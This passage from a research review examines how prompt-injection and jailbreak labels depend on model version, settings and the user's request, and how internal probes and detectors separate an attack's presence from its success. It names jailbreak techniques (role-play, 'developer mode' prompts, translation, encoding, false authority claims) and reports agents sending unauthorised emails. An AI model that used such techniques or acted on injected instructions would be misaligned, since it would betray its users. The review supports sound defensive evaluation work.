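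For the same reason, one run on each of two models is weak evidence that the models differ. Suppose a text works on Model A and fails on Model B. This would happen 54% of the time if the true success rates were 60% on A and 10% on B, and 21% of the time if the true rate were 30% on both. The result is only about 2.6 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second.

The tester would learn more from ten runs on each model. The text might work six times on A and once on B. If the models were equally vulnerable, six or more of the seven successes would occur on A only about 3% of the time.

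Averages over many texts are much more stable than the individual labels. If 1,000 texts each have a 30% success rate, one run of each will usually give an average between 27% and 33%. A second run will give a similar average, but about 420 of the labels will change. About 210 attacks will seem to have stopped working and another 210 to have started, even though the model is the same. The Arena's single runs can therefore support a comparison between two models' overall rates, even though many of the individual labels are uncertain.

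### Different settings on the same model

Even an exact model name may not identify the system a tester used. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an automated search for attack strings, against Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended message format | 77% |
| Message format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
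| Meta's format, with the model's numbers stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The model's training was the same in each row, but the attack strings probably differed. GCG searches for a new string under each configuration, and a search counted as successful if any string it produced along the way worked. The table therefore shows how settings affect the search, and they might affect saved strings differently. Some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that even with 150 prompts, an observed success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%.

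The Arena tested the same 2,449 attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. They succeeded 30% of the time on the version that reasons before answering ("thinking") and 35% of the time on the one that does not. With that many attacks, chance alone would rarely produce a five-point gap. The selection of attacks probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because 211 were chosen for having worked on the thinking version and none for having worked on the other. The thinking version is a separate release and may also have had different training, so the gap may not be entirely due to thinking.

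### Do new versions only remove successes?

A developer might expect an update to stop some attacks and leave the rest unchanged. If so, a negative label would still hold for every later version, and testers would only need to recheck the positives.

The Arena's results for Google's models seem to fit this expectation. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks were selected for having worked on it, while none were selected for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates for the remaining attacks would be about 37% and 18%.

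If a dataset maker copied the labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, at least 29% would not match the newer model's results. The share could be higher, because the overall rates don't show how many attacks failed on the old model but worked on the new one.

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reporting ways to attack AI systems, reports a similar decline. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives the company's own counts of how many jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on three successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN had to stop testing early when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The post doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the number of runs, or show whether the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were all among the earlier 130.

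Collections of known attacks tend to make new versions look safer. An attack is usually added because it worked on an existing model, sometimes by luck, and developers can train the next version to resist it. To find out whether an update also lets through attacks that used to fail, testers need texts that weren't chosen because they worked on the older version.

*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) tested four jailbreak methods on ten models, with 500 prompts for each method. The table shows how the attack success rate changed from an older model to a newer one.

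| Older model → newer model | Cipher | GPTFuzz | Jailbroken | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 57% | 16% → 89% | 12% → 28% | 52% → 77% |
| Llama 2 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | 1% → 56% | 35% → 41% | 15% → 30% | 61% → 75% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → v0.3 | 51% → 71% | 88% → 97% | 47% → 42% | 81% → 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4 Turbo | 83% → 71% | 39% → 44% | 30% → 15% | 95% → 52% |

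Success rates rose in 11 of the 16 comparisons and fell in five. Wei and colleagues say that Llama 2 was safer than Llama 3.1 against every attack, but their results for Cipher on the smaller models show the opposite. The table does support their conclusion that newer versions are not consistently safer.

Model size also mattered within a single release. Cipher prompts succeeded 77% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 1% of the time on Llama 2 70B, while the other three methods did better on the larger model. A label that names only "Llama 2" would therefore be ambiguous.

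If both of the smaller Llama models were given the same 500 GPTFuzz prompts, at least 365 prompts failed on the old version and worked on the new one. The prompts may have differed, since GPTFuzz produces them by automated search. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes several methods that avoid this problem by applying a fixed template or conversion to each question. The table shows how often each method succeeded with 160 forbidden questions on three versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

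| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt (AIM) | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" prompt | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Encoded text with added instructions | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Question with no jailbreak | 31% | 39% | 39% |

The newer versions resisted the two well-known English prompts completely, but they were more vulnerable to translated and encoded questions. On Llama 3.1, translation worked for about 34 of the 160 questions, up from about 13 on Llama 2, so at least 21 questions that failed on Llama 2 must have succeeded on Llama 3.1. The smaller rise from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 could be due to chance.

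Chu and colleagues suggest that models with strong safety training learn to reject familiar jailbreak prompts, while more capable models better understand unusual languages and encodings. An update that improves a model's general abilities could therefore make an old attack work for the first time. The newer versions were also more willing to answer the questions without a jailbreak, although Llama 3.1 was no more willing than Llama 3.

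The average success rate can stay the same across model versions while the rates for individual attack methods rise or fall. Chu and colleagues also tested prompts made for Vicuna with nine attack methods on the three Llama versions. The average success rate was 28% on all three, but between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 39% to 29% for AutoDAN prompts and rose from 13% to 23% for GPTFuzz prompts.

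Improvements don't always last, either. In *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than both the version before it and the one after it. GPT-4o generally became more resistant with each update. Because the attack methods adapted their prompts to each version's responses, these results describe each version's general resistance, not whether a particular prompt stopped working and later worked again.

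### When an outcome label expires

A label such as "worked in 3 of 10 runs on this version with these settings" remains true as a record of a test. It becomes outdated only when someone uses it to describe a different system. An old result can remain useful for years if a company keeps an open model's files and settings unchanged. With a commercial model, however, the provider may change the system without changing its name.

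The name "gpt-3.5-turbo" referred to a June 2023 version of the model until February 16, 2024, and to a January 2024 version after that. Liu, Cong and colleagues were running weekly tests of how accurately the model classified text, and several of the results changed sharply the week of the switch. Their weekly results for GPT-4 changed very little. The tests didn't include jailbreaks, but they show why expiring labels after, say, 90 days would be a poor rule: it would keep some labels long after an update and discard others while the model was still the same.

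A better rule is to treat an outcome label as expired whenever the model version or an important setting changes. If the provider doesn't announce updates, the dataset maker can rerun a small, fixed set of texts at regular intervals and retest more widely when the results change.

A retest on a new version has to include the texts that failed on the old one. If a dataset has 1,000 texts, 200 of which worked on the old version, an update might stop 120 of those from working but make 40 of the other 800 start working. A team that retests only the original 200 will find the 80 attacks that still work and miss the 40 new ones, which are a third of all the attacks that now succeed. Testing a random sample of 100 texts that had failed would find about five of the new attacks, enough to show that the negative labels also need checking.

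If the old version is still available, the team should also rerun the texts on it, because some labels will change by chance alone. Only a higher rate of change on the new version is evidence that the update made a difference.

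## Whether an attack is present and whether it worked: evidence from inside models

Most of the experiments described so far compare a text with a model's response to it. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity before it responds. This helps show whether an attack's presence and its outcome are separate, or whether a model that registers an injection also resists it.

The main tool is the probe, the kind of small classifier that Kirch and colleagues trained to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model (the activations), multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

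z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The h values are the activations, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a model has only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 82%.

The meaning of that 82% depends on the training labels. It is the estimated chance that the prompt contains an injection if the labels record presence, or that a particular model will follow the injection if they record that model's outcomes.

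### Five detection methods, split by outcome

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five methods that read the internal signals of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 injections for each model and 1,000 benign texts. Every prompt contained a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by clearly marked outside content. A language model judged each response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially did what the injected text asked, not if it just quoted or refused the injection.

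The five methods measure different things:

- PIShield is a linear probe that reads the last position in the prompt. Its training labels distinguish clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-Lens translates internal activity into words that the model might be about to produce. This version looks for concepts related to attacks, and also reads the beginning of the response.
- Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the outside content, compared with the trusted task, just before it responds.
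- The role-confusion method measures how far the model represents the outside content as if it came from the system prompt.
- The exposure probe detects whether an AI agent has just read an injection.

None of the methods was trained on the success labels. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating successful attacks from benign texts, and failed attacks from the same benign texts.

| Method | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
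|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On Qwen, PIShield scored a failed attack above a benign text in about 90% of random pairs, but it scored a successful attack above a benign text in only 64%. Attention Tracker did much better on the successful attacks.

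These differences disappear when the two groups are combined. PIShield's overall AUROC on Qwen was 0.793 and Attention Tracker's was 0.794. Each overall score is the average of the two group scores, weighted by the number of attacks in each group, and 40% of the attacks on Qwen succeeded. If only 20% had succeeded, with the same score for each group, PIShield would have reached 0.846 and Attention Tracker 0.743. A detector's score for finding injections can therefore depend on how many of them worked, even though the labels record only whether an injection is present.

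### Why the order reverses

Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong internal trace, which PIShield picks up, and that the model can use the same information to reject the attack. A subtler injection may leave a weaker trace but have more influence on the response. Attention Tracker measures something closer to that influence, because a model has to use information from the outside content to follow an instruction in it.

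The exposure probe doesn't fully fit this explanation. Like PIShield, it was trained on presence labels, but it did better on successful attacks than on failed ones. Its training examples came from AgentDojo, the test environment for agents, and may have resembled the successful attacks more closely.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length, source or type. To increase the number of successes, they replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked, raising the count from 747 to 800 on Qwen and from 335 to 569 on Gemma. All the rewrites followed one recipe, so about 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma may share features that the failed ones lack. On Qwen the share is less than 7%, too small to explain the reversal.

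The counts don't show that Qwen is easier to attack than Gemma. Gupta and Tembey describe a separate corpus for each model and do not say that the two contained the same texts, so even the original success rates, 37% on Qwen and 17% on Gemma, could differ because of the texts. The direction of the difference between successful and failed attacks is more informative because it was the same on both models for all five methods.

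### What exposure probes detect

The exposure probe comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They ran agents in AgentDojo, based on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and recorded the agents' activations just before each response. They labeled a recording positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent later followed it.

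Dong and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and tested it on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from its training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test data.

For one model, Qwen3-8B, they also trained probes on two other kinds of label. The ranges below cover four test sets.

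| What the label records | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The latest tool result contains an injection | 0.959–0.976 |
| An injection has appeared anywhere earlier | 0.874–0.932 |
| The attack eventually succeeds | 0.825–0.891 |

Success was the hardest to predict, probably partly because of timing. The probe measures only one moment, and an agent may take several more steps before it follows or ignores an injection. The middle row also records presence, but its range overlaps with the range for success.

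Qwen3-8B's behaviour after reading an injection is a clearer sign that presence and outcome are separate. Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an injection, and had another language model review the agent's written reasoning and next action. In 47.0% of the turns, the reasoning mentioned the risk but the agent failed to act defensively. In 30.9%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. In the remaining 22.1%, the agent recognised the risk and acted safely. These turns came from particularly difficult settings, so the proportions may not apply to ordinary use.

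The researchers made the model consider this information by adding a short warning to the start of its reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. In the eight hardest settings, this lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The attacks and the model were the same, so the attacks' presence labels would not change, but most of the positive outcome labels would become negative.

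### Separate probes for presence and success

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict which would work, using the same internal measurements for both. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much it draws on each piece of earlier text. For each head, they calculated:

ρ = attention to the developer's instructions / (attention to those instructions + attention to the data)

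If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions, 10% to the data and the rest to formatting markers, ρ is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

The presence probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. But when Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which injections would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707. The probe trained on outcomes reached 0.953 on the same task.

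The 0.707 is still better than guessing, so injections with higher presence scores succeeded more often. PIShield showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, where its average score was 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for failed ones. Higher confidence can go with more successes or fewer, depending on the detector, so a dataset maker can't use it to estimate whether an attack will work.

The two probes also relied on largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically used about 10 heads and the outcome probe used between 100 and 300. Qin and colleagues see this as evidence that a model registers an injection and comes under its control through different internal processes. The difference in head counts is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose a setting that made the presence probe use fewer heads.

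Whether an injection succeeded also depended on the developer's instructions. Qin and colleagues tested six versions of instructions telling Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of a text. They tried 500 injections with each version, and the number that succeeded ranged from 0 to 265.

Predicting whether an injection will succeed can reduce unnecessary blocking. With the most basic instructions, detectors that looked only for an injection blocked at least 88.8% of the inputs whose injections would have failed. A system using both probes blocked 12.4% of them and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of all attacks. But the developers had to run attacks on the model they wanted to protect before they could train the outcome probe.

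### Same meaning, different outcome

Chat models use markers to show whether text came from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models also infer the source from the text itself. An injection can then succeed through what they call role confusion, in which the model treats the injected text as coming from a more trusted source.

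One study tested attacks based on 313 harmful requests on six models, then used a language model to reword each attack without changing its argument or its meaning to a human reader. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and every model showed a drop. Changing the argument had much less effect. Attacks with a plausible argument succeeded 63% of the time, and attacks with an absurd one succeeded 60% of the time.

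If two versions of a text mean the same thing, an annotator who labels by meaning should give both the same label for whether an attack is present. Copying the label for whether the attack worked from one version to the other would often be wrong. PIDS-Bench kept the original labels when it paraphrased benign prompts, but doing the same with records of successful attacks would not have been safe.

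To test the explanation, Ye and colleagues trained probes to recognise how a model represents text from different sources. They placed the same neutral passages inside different markers so that the probes could not rely on the passages' wording. They then measured how strongly each model represented injected text as coming from the trusted source the injection imitated.

In 626 jailbreak attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. But half of those attempts used the reworded versions, so this result partly reflects the difference between the two versions. In a separate test, 1,000 injections all contained a command to send out the same private file, but the text around the command varied. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest, and the requested action can't explain that difference.

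Role confusion affects more than one model family. Ye and colleagues' attack method succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other developers. But its success rate ranged from 17% to more than 80% among the six models in the main test, even though they share this weakness.

### Could the probes be using shortcuts?

A probe can reach a high AUROC without recognising injections, because it may have learned some other difference between the attacks and the benign examples in its training data. Fomin found this problem in classifiers that could recognise the source dataset. *False Sense of Security (2025)* raises the same concern about probes for harmful requests, whose near-perfect accuracy in earlier studies came from tests on the same kinds of data used in training.

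Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show that a detection score can be misleading. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, to detect malicious banners in screenshots of web pages. They then changed the content of the banners while keeping the probe the same.

| Banner content | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC for malicious banners against this banner |
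|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it and could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish. The 0.718 suggests it may have been somewhat sensitive to the meaning, but the test used only five different harmless instructions and 20 browsing sessions.

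The test on injections in the text of a page or a tool result had a different problem. A classifier given only four numbers, including the prompt's length and how much longer it was than the clean version, reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. Clean prompts had no extra length by definition, so the test could be solved without reading the text. This doesn't show that the probes relied on length. However, the probes usually scored harmless insertions of similar length higher than the injections, which is stronger evidence against the probes.

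Dong and colleagues respond that this study used only 80 browsing sessions, and that small training sets encourage shortcuts. In their own experiments, the gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added data. Their Qwen3-8B probe, trained only on AgentDojo, scored 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks. When trained only on English data, it scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo.

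These results make it unlikely that the probes only memorised features of particular attacks or tasks, but they could still rely on a more general shortcut. Some negative examples come from turns before the agent has read any outside content, which should be easy to distinguish from turns after it has read an injection. A probe could also respond to any unexpected insertion, malicious or not. Testing this requires harmless insertions that closely resemble the attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection (2026)* adds harmless rewrites to AgentDojo's attacks for this purpose, and warns that attackers could place injections where a probe that relies on shortcuts would miss them.

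Shortcuts of this kind would make presence look easier to detect than it is. They would not explain why BASIS's presence score predicted success poorly, since that comparison included only injections. BASIS's outcome probe could also rely on shortcuts, because the type of attack and the developer's instructions both affect success. The probe might have learned to recognise those instead of signs that the model was about to comply.

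### What carries over between models

A probe trained on one model can't be applied directly to another model's activations, and the most useful layer varies from layer 2 of 32 in one Qwen model to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Dong and colleagues therefore ran transcripts from agents based on other models through Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting activations. This probe detected injections about as well as the probes trained on the other models' own activations.

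A small open model could therefore flag injections in a closed model's transcripts. All the transcripts came from AgentDojo, so a shortcut that works throughout that benchmark could have helped here too. Even so, this is direct evidence that one model can label whether an attack is present in text that another model has read.

The same study shows why outcome labels are different. The table compares how well each model's own probe detected injections with how often the attacks succeeded.

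| Model | AUROC for presence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.976 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.979 | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.977 | 1.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.949 | 0.4% |

The AUROCs are close together, but the highest attack success rate is about 60 times the lowest. The success rates aren't perfectly comparable, since Kimi K3 ran in fewer settings and Qwen3.5-2B completed only 55% of its users' tasks. Some attacks on Qwen3.5-2B may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out. Neither problem applies to the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GLM-5.2, which ran in the same 92 settings.

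Qin and colleagues found a similar contrast between two existing detectors. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.921 for all six models it protected, because it reads only the text. Known-answer detection checks whether an injection stops a model from repeating a given key, and its AUROC ranged from 0.500 on three models to 0.980 on another. It detects an injection only if the model's behavior changes, so its result is closer to an outcome label.

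Labels for whether an attack is present therefore seem to transfer between models, at least for the kinds of injection in these tests, but labels for whether it worked do not seem to. The evidence about outcome is less direct, because Dong and colleagues' transcript test covered only presence. They did not check whether a probe that predicts success on Qwen3-8B also predicts it on other models. Such a probe might still help to rank attacks by risk, but even perfect predictions for Qwen3-8B would make poor outcome labels for GLM-5.2. At the rates in the table, 1,000 injections would produce about 241 successes on Qwen3-8B and 4 on GLM-5.2, so at least 237 of the labels copied from Qwen3-8B would be wrong.

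## The same email, allowed for one user and not for another

An authorisation label can change with the user's request but, unlike an outcome label, stays the same from model to model. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether models and detectors can tell when requests in an email go beyond what the user has allowed.

### One clause and two requests

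Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In the authority version, the clause claims or implies that the recipient's AI assistant already has permission to act, for example under a company policy. In the neutral version, the clause makes an ordinary request and may add that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither version tells a model to disregard its instructions.

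In one pair, Olivia Sanchez from the contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement ready for sign-off. The authority version claims that company rules already allow the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. The neutral version says an automated acknowledgement would be fine.

The assistant could send emails, and it read each version after one of two user requests. For the contract email, the user asks only for a summary of what is pending in the restrictive request, and asks the assistant to confirm receipt of finalised contracts in the permissive one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count a reply as incorrect after the restrictive request and correct after the permissive one, whichever clause the email contains. The table shows how often two models replied.

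| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B | Intended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% | 0% |
| Restrictive | Authority | 54.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Permissive | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% | about 100% |
| Permissive | Authority | 97.7% | 99.8% | about 100% |

The claim of authority made little difference. It raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points on Llama and 3.1 on SecAlign after the restrictive request, and both models often sent replies when the claim was absent. The user's request mattered more, changing the rate by 44 to 48 points on Llama and 12 to 15 on SecAlign.

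SecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training to resist injections, yet it sent more unrequested replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training may have covered only familiar attack patterns, or been based on the assumption that outside content should never lead to an action. They did not test either explanation.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of unclear permission. The instructions for writing the dataset assumed an assistant that does only what the user explicitly asks. The system prompt in the test let the assistant consider common communication norms and instructed it to send appropriate emails without asking first. A polite acknowledgement might be acceptable under that prompt but not under the dataset instructions. The permissive case is also debatable, because Sanchez sent a draft, while the user asked for replies about finalised contracts.

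Other models can respond very differently to the same kind of email. In a sample of 150 scenarios with restrictive requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply only once (0.67%). The authorisation labels are the same for Claude and Llama, but about half of the outcome labels would differ.

A model can also avoid acting on an attack without recognising it. In another test, Llama and SecAlign summarised emails containing 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject contest, with instructions to report anything suspicious. Neither sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A dataset that used SecAlign's warnings to label whether an injection is present would miss about 45% of these injections.

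### Why the detectors scored near chance

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran Meta's two detectors on all 8,400 emails, treating the authority versions as attacks and the neutral versions as benign. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

These scores show that Meta's rule leaves out false claims of permission, not that Prompt Guard 2 broke the rule. Neither version of the emails explicitly tries to override instructions, so a detector that followed the rule perfectly would call both benign.

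The two versions differ in wording, so a detector trained on such pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of permission. But it couldn't determine from the email whether a claim was true. If Sanchez's company has the rule she mentions, an honest email would contain the same words as a dishonest one.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar gap for a harmlessly worded instruction inside an ordinary document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave it an attack probability of 0.005, and the smaller one gave it 0.003. The detector's scores depended mainly on how harmful the instruction was, although under Meta's rule harmfulness should not matter. A dataset maker who labels text with Prompt Guard 2 therefore can't assume the labels follow Meta's written rule.

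### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of its setting. A patient may share medical details with a doctor for a check-up, but the doctor would usually break a norm by sending the same details to the patient's employer.

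Five parameters describe each flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them to the actions of AI agents. The table applies them to the authority version of the contract email when the user has asked only for a summary.

| Parameter | Question | Contract email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | Olivia Sanchez |
| Receiver | Who would receive the result? | Olivia Sanchez |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are involved? | The user and the parties to the agreement |
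| Information type | What would the assistant disclose or do? | Confirm that the user has received the draft |
| Transmission principle | What permits this? | The email cites a company rule, but the user has asked only for a summary |

If the user asks the assistant to acknowledge drafts, only the last row changes. The user has then permitted the same reply, whether or not the company rule exists.

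In Nissenbaum's theory, a context is a whole area of social life, such as health care or education, with its own roles and purposes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers often apply this theory too narrowly. They reviewed nine earlier works, including one led by Bagdasarian, and found that many replaced social norms with rules for a particular task, such as sharing only the information the task requires.

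The same objection partly applies to the email experiment, which equates the transmission principle with what the user has delegated. Suppose a user tells an assistant to forward a colleague's medical note to the whole office. The user has authorised the action, but it probably breaks workplace norms. An authorisation label based only on the user's request would not record the breach.

One email may also need more than one authorisation label. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's message contained two requests, one that the user had authorised and an unauthorised one to contact somebody outside the organisation. The colleague made no false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the count fell to 0 for Claude and GPT-5.4 and to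 12 for GPT-5.2.

Earlier messages can also clarify permission. In 300 other scenarios, the user gave a colleague limited authority to instruct the agent, and the colleague then asked for something outside those limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time without history, but only 7.0% of the time when it had seen earlier requests within the limits. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An annotator who sees only the last email has less information about the limits than the agent had.

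### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent can't block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts outside the message, such as whether a department head has approved a refund.
2. The agent can't check some of these facts before it has to act.
3. An attacker can make a false claim that looks the same to the agent as a true one.
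4. The agent can respond only to the information it has, so it must treat the true and false claims alike.

It follows that a policy strict enough to stop every false claim will also reject some true ones. If p is the probability that the agent acts on a claim, it carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to 1:

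p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that acts 30% of the time would carry out 30% of the attacks and block 70% of the legitimate requests. These two rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more.

The paper makes a similar argument about judgement. An attacker can claim that a major client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting, which makes confirming it seem to serve the user's interests. The agent may also be unable to check this claim, so the same reasoning applies. But if the agent knows all the facts and still judges badly, it has made an avoidable mistake.

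The fourth premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the second and third. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof is conditional. It shows what happens when a legitimate case and an attack look identical to the agent, but it doesn't show that every system will face such a pair. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents become more independent.

The contract email poses this dilemma only if the operator lets company rules, as well as the user, authorise replies and gives the assistant no way to look those rules up. Under the stricter system prompt, the assistant may do only what the user explicitly asks. The user wants a summary, so the assistant shouldn't reply even if the company rule is real. It has all the information it needs to decide this, so replying would be an ordinary error.

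### What checked provenance would change

Provenance is a record of where information came from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested its importance with a program that revised emails after each failure, making up to 45 attempts per scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, up from 0.67% with the original emails. The successful emails often led Claude to treat the sender's claim as the user's permission.

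A system could prevent that confusion by accepting permission only through an authenticated channel from the user. Without such a check, the best emails written against Claude also worked on Gemini 3 Pro (92.6% of the time), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and GPT-5.4 (63.3%). In the earlier experiments, machine-optimised strings transferred much less well outside their source model's family, although the tasks were different.

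Confirming who sent a message doesn't establish what that person may authorise. Chang and colleagues give the example of an employee who sends an attack from inside an organisation whose system treats internal email as trusted. A genuine sender can also be mistaken about a company rule, and an attacker can take over a genuine account.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant that reads a recipe website. The user has asked it to order the ingredients, and text on the website tells it which payment method to use. The purchase serves the user's task, but only the user should choose how to pay. Confirming that the text really came from the website would not make the instruction acceptable.

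The framework's formal rule doesn't capture this example. Under that rule, an instruction from an outside source is acceptable if the resulting action serves the user's task, and Siu and colleagues say that this purchase serves it. An annotator would need a stricter rule that also covers which decisions users have reserved for themselves.

The impossibility argument also leaves out how common attacks are and how much harm each error does. If 999 of 1,000 indistinguishable requests for an acknowledgement are honest, an assistant makes one mistake by answering them all and 999 by refusing them all. For large payments, one mistake could do more harm than many refusals, so the assistant should probably ask the user first. Asking takes time, but the user's answer can show whether the request is honest.

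OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limiting the damage a misled agent can do. It compares recognising a malicious input to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In ChatGPT, one safeguard checks whether the assistant would send information from a conversation to a third party, and if so, asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The safeguard depends on what the agent is about to do, so it can work even when a filter has misjudged the text.

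In practice, defences reduce usefulness by varying amounts. Chang and colleagues tested several defences on GPT-5.6 Luna, using 40 injections they had adapted to fit the user's task more closely.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, which separates planning from outside data | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| A DeBERTa text classifier | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections | 7.5% | 90% |

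Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. PromptArmor and the text classifier allowed the same number of successful attacks, but the agent completed more than twice as many tasks with PromptArmor. Much of the classifier's harm to task completion therefore came from its design, not from an unavoidable conflict between security and usefulness. With only 40 cases, one more successful attack would raise a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

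### Three meanings of "malicious text"

Existing definitions classify text as malicious based on the author's intent, the lack of authorisation, or the effect on a model. Whether "malicious text" makes sense without naming a model depends on which of these the definition uses.

In its developer documentation, Meta defines prompt attacks as prompts intended to subvert what the developer wants the model to do. To apply this definition to the contract email, an annotator has to know whether Sanchez was lying. If she had misread the company's rules, the email would contain a false claim but no malicious intent.

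The text alone often doesn't show its author's purpose. Khodayari and colleagues could not determine a specific purpose for about 2,600 (17%) of the 15,387 injections they found on the web. They classify instructions that make an AI system produce nonsense as offensive. But website operators placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites, and some of those operators may only have wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content.

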